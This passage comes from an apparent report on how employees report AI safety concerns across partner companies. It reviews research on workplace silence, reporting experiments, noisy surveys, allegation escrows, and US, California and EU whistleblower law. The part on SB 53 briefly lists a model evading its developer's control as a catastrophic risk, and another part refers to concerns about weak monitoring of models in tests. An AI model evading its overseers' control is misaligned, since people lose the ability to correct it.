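Of the 34 people who had kept quiet, 26 indicated that colleagues knew about the same issue and were also uncomfortable raising it. One man at an electronics firm said that everyone around him was frustrated with a faulty system, "but nobody in Texas is responding." A manager who hasn't heard about a problem therefore can't assume that employees are unaware of it.

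The sample was small, came from one university's classes, and leaned towards finance and consulting, which limits how far these results apply. People mostly avoided talking about a boss's or colleague's performance, the way the organisation worked, and pay. Eight people mentioned ethics or fairness, and the study had no category for an unsafe product.

### Unspoken rules

People can also stay silent without weighing up the consequences each time. Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, examined taken-for-granted beliefs about when speaking up at work is risky or inappropriate. In interviews at a large corporation, they found that such beliefs made employees reluctant to offer even suggestions meant to help the company. A blog summary, *Implicit voice theories* (2012), lists five of them:

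- the boss will take criticism of a piece of work personally;
- a person needs solid data or a solution before speaking;
- nobody should go over the boss's head;
- nobody should embarrass the boss;
- speaking up has bad consequences for the speaker.

Several of these rules applied to Roger Boisjoly the night before the Challenger launch, since he had no figure for the danger and did not go over his managers' heads. The cloud engineer would have to break even more of them, because the engineer has no proof that the review is missing, the manager wants the launch, and the question might embarrass the partner in front of a customer. Telling staff that "all concerns are welcome" probably won't change these habits. It would be more useful to tell them that the intake accepts questions without evidence and that bypassing a manager is a normal way to use it.

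The rules also seem to persist when leaders try to make workplaces friendlier. In MIT Sloan Management Review's *What You Still Can't Say at Work*, Detert reports seeing many leaders improve psychological safety, yet finds that most of what people say still doesn't challenge the core power structure. A team could score well on Edmondson's questions and still have one topic, such as the launch date, that everyone knows to avoid.

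### Intending to report and reporting

Asking people what they would do about wrongdoing is easier than finding people who have faced it. Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran (2005), in *Whistleblowing in Organizations*, pooled 193 correlations from 26 samples covering 18,781 people. They found that characteristics of the person, the workplace and the wrongdoing were more closely related to the intention to report than to actual reporting. A company that surveys its staff about hypothetical cases will therefore tend to overestimate how well it can predict actual reporting.

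Some of that difference could reflect study design, because few of the underlying studies measured both intended and actual reporting. Oelrich (2021), in *Intention without action*, measured both in one survey of 1,416 employees in China, Germany and Russia, all at companies with at least 100 staff. Nearly one in five had suspected a significant economic crime, such as fraud or corruption, at their current company. Oelrich asked those people whether they had reported it, and asked everyone else how likely they would be to report such a crime if they suspected one.

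On a scale from 1 to 5, the people imagining a case averaged 3.35. Those who had faced a real one averaged 2.70, with "no" scored as 1 and "yes" as 5, so a little over 40% had reported it. The two groups were different people, though, and reporting may be more dangerous at companies where employees come across fraud. If so, the gap is not entirely due to people failing to act on good intentions under pressure.

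Fear was associated with less reporting in both groups, but in the main analysis its coefficient was four times as large for real decisions (−0.32) as for imagined ones (−0.08). Oelrich concludes that people underestimate how much fear will affect them. The size of the difference is doubtful because real decisions could score only 1 or 5, while imagined ones could score anywhere from 1 to 5, and that alone can make a relationship look steeper. When Oelrich kept only the people who had called reporting "very likely" or "very unlikely", the coefficients were −0.40 and −0.35, and the difference was not statistically significant. The difference reappeared when Oelrich divided the answers less strictly.

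Personal characteristics did little to predict who reported. Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran had found more actual reporting among women and longer-serving employees, but gender, length of service and rank made no clear difference in Oelrich's survey. A partnership would therefore gain little from trying to identify the sort of employee who speaks up.

Estimates of how many people stay silent vary widely. *Psychological and Hierarchical Closeness as Opposing Factors in Whistleblowing* (Batolas, Perkovic and Mitkidis, 2022) cites a 2018 survey by the Ethics & Compliance Initiative in which nearly 30% of employees who had observed misconduct did not report it. In Oelrich's survey, the share was nearly 60%. Oelrich asked only about serious economic crime, and in different countries, so neither figure is a good estimate of how many engineers would stay silent about a skipped model test.

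People's willingness to report wrongdoing also depends on their relationship with the wrongdoer. Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran had found, surprisingly, that people were more willing to report someone close to them. Batolas and colleagues suspected that "close" combined two things, personal ties and similar rank, and pooled 22 experiments on reporting intentions to separate them. People were less willing to report a friend or trusted colleague (by about 0.46 standard deviations) and more willing to report someone near their own rank (by about 0.34).

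That evidence suggests that an engineer would find it easier to report a stranger at a partner company than a teammate, unless the stranger is a senior executive. But senior executives often make release decisions. Loyalty could also keep the engineer silent, because the engineer's own colleagues may suffer if the partner takes offence and gives the next contract to another company.

### Fear and futility

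Fear of punishment and the belief that reporting is pointless both lead to silence, but they need different remedies. Confidentiality and protection from retaliation address fear, but they don't help someone who expects the report to go unread. That person needs evidence that earlier reports changed something.

Suppose 100 people keep quiet about a hazard: 40 only because they fear punishment, 30 only because they expect nothing to change, and 30 for both reasons. If they were perfectly protected from retaliation, 40 would report the hazard. If the channel were perfectly responsive, 30 would, and with both changes all 100 would. A company that improved only one might see a disappointing rise in reports and wrongly conclude that the change hadn't worked.

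Survey design often makes it hard to tell which problem a company has. Oelrich's "fear of retaliation" scale combined three questions, about negative consequences at work, doubts that the company would investigate thoroughly, and doubts that it would keep the reporter's identity confidential. The second is about whether reporting would be futile. Combining the questions made statistical sense because people tended to answer all three alike, but a manager who saw only the combined score would not know whether to hire an investigator or tighten confidentiality.

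Reporting was more common where employees knew of compliance measures such as a code of conduct, training and a compliance officer. Those measures had no clear relationship with the combined fear scale, so they may help mainly by telling people what counts as misconduct and where to report it.

The AI cases include examples of both fear and futility. Shane Jones signed a public letter, so his main problem was the lack of an answer. The dismissals of Korbak, Balesni and Wang are more likely to make staff afraid. The OpenAI executives' response to the emails about monitoring could persuade colleagues that warnings are futile.

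In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that Karl Koch co-leads, called OpenAI's revised policy the most comprehensive of any leading AI company's. It warned, however, that well-informed insiders might still avoid the channel, partly because the policy does not show how independent the compliance team is from executives. This is an advocacy group's judgment rather than a survey result, but it is plausible, because staff would have reason to fear speaking up and to think it futile if the compliance team answered to the executive who set the launch date.

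### Who suffers retaliation

Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran concluded that features of the workplace probably predict retaliation better than those of the person who reports. Batolas and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who reported high-ranking wrongdoers were more likely to face retaliation. If these findings hold, changing who receives reports will protect staff more than advising them to be tactful, and a concern about a chief executive's release decision needs a route that bypasses that executive.

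AIWI cites research by Kohn and others which found that internal whistleblowers bring over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under US federal whistleblower laws. AIWI suggests that raising concerns internally may increase the risk of retaliation, but the figure doesn't establish that. Suppose 950 of 1,000 reporters go to their employer and 50 go outside, and one in ten of each group suffers retaliation. Internal reporters would account for 95 of the 100 cases, although both routes were equally risky. Comparing the risks requires the number of people who used each route, including those who suffered no retaliation and never went to court.

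Surveys can reach those missing people, but it is hard to identify retaliation from their answers. An employee who misses a promotion after reporting a concern may blame the report when the other candidate was better, or may never learn that the report was the reason. Instead of asking whether someone "experienced retaliation", it would be better to ask about specific events, such as a changed assignment or a lost contract, and check the answers against employment records.

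### AI workers and partner companies

AIWI has been running an anonymous survey with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved it. Employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta can take part. The questions cover what people know about possible concerns, how companies evaluate them, which channels exist and what stops people from speaking up. AIWI plans to publish a report.

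The survey's protections for respondents make its results harder to check. Respondents need not say which company employs them, so AIWI has to detect impostors through its recruitment links, inconsistent answers and small details that only an insider would know. On its website, AIWI promises "no metadata collection" but also says that it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey. AIWI may mean two different kinds of data, but the apparent contradiction might deter nervous employees from completing the survey.

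The choice of whether to take part could skew the results in either direction. People with a grievance have more reason to answer a whistleblowing group's survey, which would exaggerate the problem, but the most frightened people may not respond, which would understate it. A random sample drawn from staff lists would avoid much of this bias, but AIWI would need the companies' help to get one, and employees might trust the survey less if their employer had supplied their names.

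OpenAI and Microsoft staff can both answer AIWI's survey, but AIWI will not compare companies, so its report is unlikely to show whether concerns stall more often on one side of a partnership than the other. The survey covers only the six companies' employees, which leaves out labelling agencies' workers, outside evaluators and staff at a cloud distributor such as AWS.

Edmondson, Milliken and colleagues, and Oelrich surveyed people about their own employers, so applying their findings to contractors and partners' staff takes some guesswork. A contractor may fear that the agency will lose its client, which is a different worry from being fired, and may think a report is futile because nobody at the agency knows whom to call at the developer. The usual questions about "your manager" and "your company" would not capture either concern.

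A partnership could ask staff separately about each possible reason for staying silent: whether their employer would punish them, whether the partner would punish their employer, whether the message would reach someone at the partner who could act, and whether that person would act. It should ask about the last real concern each person had, since people tend to answer more optimistically about imagined ones. An outside body would need to collect the answers and withhold results for very small groups to protect anonymity.

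The partners could then compare the answers with their own records. If 20 people say they raised a concern with the other company and that company logged only 12, some of the missing concerns may have been lost on the way or gone to someone who never wrote them down. This comparison doesn't rely on the same people to report both what they did and what happened next.

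## Experiments and formal models of reporting

In Oelrich's survey, employees who knew about their company's compliance measures reported more often, but companies with such measures may differ from others in many ways. Experimenters avoid this problem by assigning people to conditions at random, so they can trace a difference in reporting to the condition they changed. But most of them work in laboratories, where participants can't lose their jobs for reporting.

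### When several people know

In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Darley and Latané (1968) tested whether people are slower to report an emergency when they think others know about it too. Students at New York University sat in separate rooms and talked over an intercom. One voice, a recording, mentioned being prone to seizures and later seemed to have one, choking and asking for help. The students could not hear what any other listener was doing.

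| Listeners, including the student | Students tested | Reported before the victim's voice cut out | Average response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds |
| 2 | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds |
| 5 | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds |

The students who did nothing were still concerned. Many had trembling hands and asked the experimenter whether the victim was all right. Darley and Latané attributed their inaction to diffusion of responsibility: when others are present, each person bears less of the duty to act and the blame for not acting, and can assume somebody else has already done something. Scores on personality tests did not predict who would report.

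Five listeners also give the victim five chances of help. If each listener decides independently and reports with probability P, the chance that at least one of n listeners reports is 1 − (1 − P)ⁿ. Using the figures in the table, this chance is 85% for one listener, 86% for two and 84% for five. Extra listeners therefore barely changed the chance of help by the time the voice cut out, but they delayed help. The chance that the victim had been helped after 45 seconds was about 50% with one listener and zero with five.

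Five engineers at two companies who can all see that a safety review is missing may be no more likely to report it than one engineer would be, and they may take longer. The analogy with the students is loose, because the students were strangers with a few minutes to act. Engineers can discuss the problem for days, and might either agree on who will speak up or talk each other out of worrying. The students also knew whom to tell, since an assistant was down the corridor, and they had no employer to offend. The percentages are rough because two of the groups had only 13 students each.

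Still, something similar may have happened to Shane Jones, when Microsoft and OpenAI each had some reason to think replying was the other's job. For each release, a partnership could name one person who must confirm that the review took place, instead of relying on volunteers.

### Rewards and public approval

Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2020) studied what makes a single employee report a manager in *Motivating Whistleblowers*. Their experiment had 471 participants at a laboratory in California. Groups of three played the manager and two employees of a firm, while six other people in each session played the public. The manager could double a fund that the firm's members shared by breaking the law, but doing so cost each member of the public $1. The employees therefore gained from the misconduct they could report.

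Each of the two employees decided in advance whether to report the manager if the manager broke the law. Reporting cost the employee $2.50 and the manager $7. To stop the employees from waiting for each other, the experimenters picked one at random and carried out only that person's decision.

The experimenters varied whether a whistleblower received $5, whether the public could send the whistleblower a smiling or frowning face, and whether the public knew that the lawbreaking cost them money.

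| Share of employees willing to report | No reward | $5 reward |
|---|---|---|
| Harm hidden, public cannot respond | 19% | 59% |
| Harm hidden, public can respond | 9% | 40% |
| Harm visible, public cannot respond | 23% | 21% |
| Harm visible, public can respond | 18% | 57% |

The reward raised reporting by 31 to 40 percentage points in three of the four situations and had no effect in the fourth. Butler and colleagues suggest that payment may have displaced a moral motive there, but they did not design the experiment to test this. With only about 26 employees per condition on average, the lack of effect could also be due to chance.

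The prospect of the public's reaction reduced reporting by about 15 points overall when the public did not know it was being harmed. Employees may have expected people to see them as disloyal. The public usually knows nothing about an AI model's flaws before release, so this result gives some support to keeping reporters' names private.

Rewards don't always increase reporting. *Hijacking the Moral Imperative* describes an experiment in which incentive programs, in certain contexts, led to less reporting than offering no incentive. Butler and colleagues also cite a bribery experiment by Abbink and Wu, in which rewards and amnesty for whistleblowers strongly deterred one-off corrupt deals but had a limited effect when the same parties dealt with each other repeatedly. The repeated dealings are closer to those between partner companies, although the experiment measured deterrence of wrongdoing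 and did not involve safety.

The game was also much simpler than the decision a cloud engineer would face. Employees knew that the manager had broken the law and exactly what reporting would cost them. The reward was certain, unlike an SEC award. Reporting punished the manager but did not return the public's money. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether people report more readily when they could still prevent the harm, which is the usual situation before a model is released.

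### Hiding a report in noise

A reward compensates people for the risk of retaliation. Another approach is to reduce that risk by limiting what the accused person can learn.

A company that responds too readily to complaints can end up receiving none, according to a game-theoretic model in *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (2018) by the economists Sylvain Chassang and Gerard Padró i Miquel. Suppose the company inspects a department only when an employee complains, so that each inspection reveals to the manager that someone complained. If only one employee knows about a problem, the manager can threaten to retaliate against that employee if an inspector comes. This threat is easy to make because the manager has to carry it out only if the employee talks.

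If the company also inspects some departments at random, an inspection no longer proves that anyone complained. A manager who retaliates after every inspection will sometimes punish an employee who said nothing, so keeping quiet protects employees less.

A company can add noise to a survey for the same reason. Suppose 1,000 workers say whether their supervisor has harassed them, and 50 of them (5%) answer "yes". The survey system leaves those answers alone but turns 20% of the 950 "no" answers into "yes", which adds 190. It now holds 240 "yes" records, or 24% of the total. Anyone who knows the 20% rate can work back to the original share:

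(0.24 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) = 0.05, or 5%

Only 50 of the 240 "yes" records, about 21%, are real. A supervisor who saw one worker's "yes" should still think the worker had probably answered "no".

Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, give a condition for when a harassed worker will answer truthfully:

B + (1 − π)(S − pK) ≥ 0

Here B is the worker's satisfaction from taking action, S is the benefit of the company finding out, and p is the worker's estimate of the chance that the answer leaks. K is the harm from retaliation, which rises with the supervisor's confidence that the worker really complained. π is the share of "no" answers that the system changes to "yes".

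In an invented example, B and S are each 1, p is 0.5, and K is 10 times the supervisor's confidence. Without noise, a leaked "yes" makes the supervisor certain, so K is 10, the left side is 1 + (1 − 5) = −3, and the worker keeps quiet. With 20% noise and the supervisor's confidence down to 21%, K is about 2.1 and the left side is about 0.96, so the worker reports. Nearly all of the improvement comes from the fall in K. The factor (1 − π) helps a little, because a worker who answers "no" may end up with a "yes" on record anyway.

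### A trial in two garment factories

Boudreau and colleagues tested noisy reporting at a Bangladeshi clothing manufacturer with more than 25,000 employees. Interviewers from a university institute phoned workers outside working hours, and 2,245 workers at two plants took part. The researchers randomly assigned workers either to answer questions about their supervisor directly or to answer under a system that changed 20% of "no" answers to "yes". They also varied whether the interviewer spent extra time building rapport and whether the survey asked for the worker's team and supervisor.

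| Behaviour by the direct supervisor | Reported by the comparison group | Increase due to noise | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | 9.9% | 4.5 points | 45% |
| Physical harassment | 1.5% | 4.4 points | 290% |
| Sexual harassment | 1.8% | 4.8 points | 271% |

The researchers had already corrected for the false "yes" records, so these increases represent real answers. The relative increases for physical and sexual harassment look very large because so few workers reported either when asked directly, but adding noise led only four or five more workers per hundred to report each type of behaviour. Building rapport had no clear effect overall, and leaving out the questions about team and supervisor had at most a weak effect.

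The company's ordinary channels would have missed most of the sexual harassment. From the direct answers, Boudreau and colleagues estimated that about 1.9% of workers had experienced it and reported it internally. From the noisy survey, they estimated that 7.7% had experienced it, about four times as many. Even that estimate is probably too low, because some workers may have kept quiet despite the protection.

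It is less certain that workers were responding to the noise itself. Besides explaining how it worked, interviewers told workers that the system made it safe to report a problem, and that reassurance could have had its own effect. Two checks suggest that the reassurance was not the main cause. About 91% of the workers in the noisy group correctly answered both questions testing whether they understood the system. When interviewers then asked both groups a sensitive question without noise, about supervisors obstructing requests for leave, the groups gave similar answers. The researchers accept that these checks are not conclusive, and suggest comparing the 20% system with one that uses the same wording but guarantees only one "yes" in every 100 responses.

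Noise also works only if people trust whoever adds it. In an older method, randomized response, respondents add the noise themselves. They might roll a die in private and say "yes" on a one or a two, regardless of the truth. Frightened people often ignore the die and say "no", so any recorded "yes" looks genuine. Having the system change the answers solves that problem, but workers then have to believe that it does change them. In an AI partnership, an outside body would probably earn that trust more easily than the developer or its distributor.

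### What a noisy "yes" is worth

A partnership could use a noisy survey to ask its whole workforce, including labelling contractors, whether they have recently seen a required safety check skipped. If the estimated share who had seen this rose from 2% to 8%, the partners would know they had a problem without knowing who had reported it.

The method is much less precise for a small team. Suppose 40 people work on a model and two of them have seen a skipped check. If the system changes each "no" independently with a 20% chance, it will create between five and ten false "yes" records in most surveys, and that variation can easily hide the two real reports. Boudreau and colleagues reduced the variation by fixing in advance how many answers the system would set to "yes", which would be eight of the 40 here. This would cut the standard error of the estimated rate from about 7.7 percentage points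 to 1.7. It also weakens the protection for people who report, because anyone who knows the fixed number and sees ten "yes" records can tell that at least two are real.

Noisy survey answers are poorly suited to urgent warnings about one hazard. If such a survey indicated that one engineer had seen a skipped review, with a 21% chance that the answer was real, the intake team could hardly stop a launch on that basis. Boudreau and colleagues suggest mild responses to noisy reports, such as sending a manager to a training seminar, and say that firing the manager would be inappropriate. Their trial did not test even mild responses, since executives received only overall results. If a recorded "yes" began to affect promotions, some workers might use the system to falsely accuse supervisors.

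For a single hazard, it would be better to keep the report accurate and add the noise to the inspections, as in Chassang and Padró i Miquel's game. Suppose the partners check the safety paperwork of every reported release and a random 20% of the rest. If people report 2% of releases, reports account for about 9% of the checks (2 out of 21.6 per 100 releases). The intake receives the engineer's exact report, while the launch team sees what looks like a routine check. This protects the engineer only as long as the check looks routine. A detailed question about a small meeting would give the engineer away, and the partners can't disguise a halted launch by halting others at random.

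### Holding reports until they match

Some people would report if they knew that others would too. *Information Escrows* (Ayres and Unkovic, 2012) proposes an allegation escrow for them. A person deposits a confidential report with a trusted intermediary, who forwards it only after receiving a set number of reports about the same individual. If the number is two, nobody has to accuse a powerful person alone.

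Depositors also don't know whether anyone has reported before them, so if two people describe the same behaviour, an investigator has less reason to suspect that the second copied the first. An escrow could help people who are unsure whether what they saw was wrong, since their report will go forward only if someone else was troubled too.

Ayres and Unkovic simulated the effect of an escrow on professors who harass one to four students. Without an escrow, each victim had a 10% chance of making the first complaint. With an escrow, 5% of victims who would have complained directly used it instead, as did 15% of those who would have stayed silent.

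| Students harassed | Investigated, no escrow | Investigated, with escrow | Chance that a deposit finds no match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 9.5% | 100% |
| 2 | 19.0% | 20.1% | 86% |
| 3 | 27.1% | 30.7% | 74% |
| 4 | 34.4% | 40.7% | 64% |

Overall, the chance of an investigation rose from 27.3% to 31.2%. Ayres and Unkovic chose the inputs after informally asking professors and students what seemed plausible, so the result shows how an escrow could help but does not predict by how much. It also depends on the assumption that 12 of every 13 harassers have more than one victim. When a harasser has only one victim, the escrow can only do harm, because a deposit is never released. If half, rather than 5%, of the victims who would have complained directly had used the escrow instead, the chance of investigating a professor with a single victim would have fallen from 10% to 5%.

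The garment trial offers some evidence on how often an escrow would receive a second report. When at least one surveyed worker in a team reported sexual harassment under the noisy system, the chance that another did was only 8%. Boudreau and colleagues conclude that escrows are unlikely to help such isolated victims. But they based that figure on about seven workers per team, and the average team had 53 members. At their estimated rate of 7.7%, a team of that size would include about four victims, so an escrow open to everyone might find more matches than they suggest.

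Matching reports also seem plausible in an AI partnership when a problem is widely known. In the interviews by Milliken and colleagues, most people who had kept quiet said that their coworkers knew about the same issue. An escrow covering several companies could also connect reports that no single company would see together, such as a cloud engineer's note about a missing review and an outside evaluator's complaint that the developer had cancelled a test.

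Waiting for a matching report could be disastrous when a hazard is rare and severe, because only one person may be in a position to see the flaw, and the model may be released before anyone else notices it. Matching would also be harder than in harassment cases, where two reports name the same person. The engineer and the evaluator might describe the same problem in such different words that the intermediary would not connect them, since intermediaries in most existing escrows have little discretion.

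Ayres and Unkovic would let people report directly even after making a deposit, but that doesn't help a frightened engineer who waits for a match that never comes. An escrow for AI safety would need someone with technical knowledge to read each deposit on the day it arrived. Depositors would also have to agree in advance that a warning of severe harm could go forward without a match, and that any other deposit about a release would go forward before the launch date. Engineers who accepted those terms would lose some of the safety in numbers that drew them to the escrow, so the intermediary would still have to conceal their identities.

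## What the law protects when a report crosses a company boundary

Suppose a staffing agency employs a contractor and assigns them to a cloud company that sells a developer's AI model. The contractor learns that the developer released the model without an agreed safety review and reports it, and the agency then fires them. Whether the contractor has a legal claim depends on who employed them, what they reported and to whom.

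| Law | Does it cover the contractor? | What must the report concern? | Who may receive it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act (US, 2002) | Probably, if the agency has a lasting contract with a publicly traded company | Fraud against shareholders and some other federal fraud | A federal agency, Congress, or a supervisor or investigator at the contractor's employer |
| Dodd-Frank Act (US, 2010) | Yes, once they have reported to the SEC | A breach of securities law | The SEC |
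| California's general whistleblower law | Yes, as the agency's employee | A breach of any law | A public body, or a superior or investigator at the employer |
| SB 53 (California, 2025) | Probably not | A catastrophic risk or a breach of the act | The state attorney general, a federal authority, or certain people at the developer |
| EU whistleblower directive (2019) | Yes, if EU law governs the working relationship | A breach of EU law in listed areas | A company channel, a public authority and, in some cases, the public |

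The contractor could also write directly to the developer, the company best placed to carry out the missing review, but none of these laws clearly protects the contractor for doing so.

### Federal law in the United States

In 2014 the Supreme Court held, six to three, that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of a public company's private contractors and subcontractors as well as the company's own employees (SCOTUSblog, *Lawson v. FMR LLC*). Jackie Lawson and Jonathan Zang worked for private firms that managed Fidelity's mutual funds. The funds were public companies but had no employees, so a law covering only a public company's own staff would have protected nobody who saw how the funds were run. Justice Ginsburg noted in the majority opinion that Congress had passed the act after the collapse of Enron, when outside accountants and lawyers were among those well placed to notice fraud.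 Justice Sotomayor objected in dissent that the ruling could let a babysitter bring a federal case against a parent who worked for a public company.

The majority answered that the protection may have limits, according to Morgan Lewis' *SOX Protections for Employees of Public Companies’ Contractors and Subcontractors* (2014). For example, a firm might count as a contractor only if its work lasts for a significant period. An agency that supplies a cloud company with staff year after year would probably qualify, but an evaluator hired for three weeks might not.

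The subject of the report is a bigger obstacle because, as with SEC awards, a skipped safety review would probably count only if the company had misled its investors about it. Even then, the act protects an internal report only if it goes to the employee's supervisor or to someone working for the employer who can investigate misconduct, and the developer's staff are neither.

The Dodd-Frank Act offers more generous remedies than Sarbanes-Oxley, including double back pay and a direct route to federal court. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, an employee must first complain to the Labor Department, usually within 180 days. But Dodd-Frank does not protect people who have reported only internally. Paul Somers told senior management at Digital Realty Trust that he suspected breaches of securities law, and the company fired him before he had told the SEC. The Supreme Court ruled against him unanimously in 2018,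 according to SCOTUSblog's *Digital Realty Trust, Inc. v. Somers*. Holland & Hart's *Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Protection Extends Only to Employees Who Report to SEC* adds that reporting to an outside body other than the SEC does not count either.

If the contractor tells the cloud company on Monday, loses the job on Wednesday and writes to the SEC on Friday, Dodd-Frank does not cover the dismissal because it happened before the report to the SEC. The SEC's 120-day rule would still protect the contractor's place in line for an award.

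Staff working on federal contracts have wider protection. The law already protects employees of defence contractors and subcontractors who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if no one has broken a law. In May 2026 the Senate passed a bill to extend that protection to reprisals ordered by a federal employee, according to congress.wiki's *Record* (2026). Private partnerships have the same gap, since a developer could ask the cloud company to remove the contractor without retaliating against anyone on its own payroll.

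A proposed federal law would fill several of these gaps. Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025. It would cover independent contractors as well as employees. It would also protect reports that a company had failed to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger from AI, so the contractor would not have to identify a broken law. Twenty-two groups backed the bill in a letter, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. As of June 2026, however, LegisLetter's *S. 1792* listed no action on the bill since the Senate referred it to committee on the day it was introduced. If Congress does not pass the bill before the session ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

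### California's SB 53

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53), signed in September 2025, applies to frontier developers, those that have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its strongest protections are for a "covered employee", which it defines as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents".

A covered employee may report a breach of the act or a "specific and substantial danger" arising from a catastrophic risk. The act defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also happen in one of a few ways, such as a model helping to create a biological weapon or evading its developer's control. If the employee shows that the report contributed to their dismissal, the developer must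 prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also provide an anonymous internal channel. They must give the person who made the report monthly updates, and share reports and responses at least quarterly with officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses. These rules would not have helped Shane Jones, because he worked for Microsoft rather than OpenAI and went public after two weeks of silence, before a monthly update would have been due.

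These protections probably don't cover the contractor, because the agency employs them, not the developer. An earlier version of the bill protected contractors too. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists their removal among the changes made to meet opponents' concerns. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* suggests that contractors who work full-time for one company on long contracts might persuade a court to treat them as its employees. It also notes that outside evaluators get no protection.

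The cloud company's safety staff might be covered if the company has trained a frontier model itself. But the act refers to dangers from "the frontier developer's activities", which most naturally means the employer's activities. The staff would have a stronger case if the danger came from the cloud company storing or deploying the partner's model than if it came from the partner's training methods.

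The contractor still has some options in California:

- The attorney general's whistleblower hotline takes calls about possible breaches of law.
- The state's Office of Emergency Services must accept reports of critical safety incidents from the public. It must review the reports that developers send, but only "may" review the public's.
- Frontier developers must publish a way for people to contact them when they release a model, though the act sets no deadline for a reply.

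The Institute for Law & AI criticises the state's channels for having no confidentiality requirement. That criticism seems too strong for the hotline, because the Assembly committee describes an existing duty to keep the caller's identity confidential during the initial review.

SB 53 also makes the state's general whistleblower law more useful. A large developer breaks SB 53 if it fails to follow its own published safety framework. If the framework promised the missing review, the contractor could report a breach of law to the attorney general, and the general law would probably protect them from retaliation by the agency. The general law would be much less likely to protect them if they sent the same message to the developer, because its protection for internal reports covers reports to people at the worker's own employer.

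A late version of California's *SB 1047*, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required a developer to open its anonymous reporting channel to employees of contractors and subcontractors working on its most powerful models. They would have had the same anonymity and protection from retaliation as the developer's own staff. This would have made part of the mutual-access design compulsory, though only the developer would have had to open its channel. Newsom's veto message objected mainly to the bill's choice of which models to regulate, so the veto is little evidence against opening the channel to contractors.

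According to the Institute for Law & AI, New York's general law covers contractors and protects reports of danger to public health and safety even when no law has been broken. Contractors who see the same lapse could therefore have different rights depending on the state they work in.

### The EU directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019) covers people who learn of a breach through their work, including those working under contractors, subcontractors and suppliers. The breach can be at another organisation they deal with through their job, so a contractor can report a developer without being its employee.

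The directive also protects, where relevant, the company the person works for. If the developer cancelled a supplier's contract because one of the supplier's workers had reported a breach, the supplier might have its own claim. This addresses the fear that speaking up will make an employer lose its main client, which most whistleblower laws do not address.

Companies with at least 50 workers must run an internal channel for their own workers but can choose whether to open it to contractors' and suppliers' staff. If the developer has kept its channel closed to outsiders, it is unclear whether an email from the contractor would count as a protected internal report. The safer choice is to use the agency's channel or go directly to a public authority, which the directive allows. An authority that lacks the power to deal with a report must forward it to an authority that can and tell the reporter.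 The directive places no similar duty on a company that receives a report about its partner.

#### Can several companies share one channel?

Large corporate groups wanted to run a single channel at headquarters, arguing that central investigators could spot patterns and that employees of a small subsidiary would be easy to identify. The European Commission (2021) rejected this in a letter replying to companies, saying that each legal entity with 50 or more workers must have its own channel and that any other reading would be against the law. A group may also run a central channel, and employees can then choose which to use. The Commission reasoned that people had failed to report partly because they did not know where to go or lacked a trusted local contact.

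Not all national laws have followed the Commission. According to Freshfields, the Swedish authorities considered themselves bound by the directive's reference to each "legal entity", while Denmark let group arrangements continue as long as they proved compatible with EU law.

Under the Commission's view, large AI partners also could not replace their own channels with a shared one. They could add a joint channel, however, and the directive lets a company hire an outside body to run its channel. Companies with 50 to 249 workers may share resources for receiving and investigating reports, even if they have no corporate link, but each remains responsible for confidentiality, feedback and fixing the problem. A labelling agency and a small evaluator could share an investigator under this rule.

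When only another company in the group can fix a problem, the Commission says the subsidiary should ask the reporter's permission before passing on the facts. A reporter who refuses can withdraw the report and go to an authority. The same practice would suit unrelated AI partners, because someone who trusts their own employer may not want the developer to learn what they said.

#### Reports about the AI Act

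The directive was due to cover breaches of the EU's AI Act from 2 August 2026. The European Commission began enforcing the act on that date, according to its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Before then, the directive protected reports about AI only if they also fell within an area it already covered, such as product safety or data protection.

The EU approved amendments to the act in June 2026. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) says the amendments help companies comply while keeping the law's main provisions. They also postponed the rules for high-risk systems. Developers cannot breach those rules until they apply, so there is less to report for now, although the directive does cover breaches that are "very likely to occur".

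Reports about general-purpose models have a firmer basis. Koivula and Koch, in a guide for whistleblowers, give the example of an employee who reports inadequate cybersecurity for a model with systemic risk. They consider it unclear whether the directive covers risks from a model that a company uses only internally. If it doesn't, it could exclude concerns like those OpenAI employees raised about poor monitoring of models during tests. Koivula and Koch also say the directive protects people only if EU law governs their working relationship, so a contractor in California on a US contract would normally get no protection.

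Someone "professionally connected" to a model's provider can report anonymously to the EU's AI Office, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. The office aims to acknowledge a report within seven working days and to say within 14 whether it can handle the case, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. Feedback on any action may take three months, or six in exceptional cases, so the model may well be on sale before a contractor who reports a concern hears what the office has done.

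### Confidentiality agreements between companies

A developer usually requires its cloud partner to keep test results secret and to bind the partner's staff and suppliers to the same terms. The contractor may therefore have signed an agreement that protects the secrets of a company they have never worked for.

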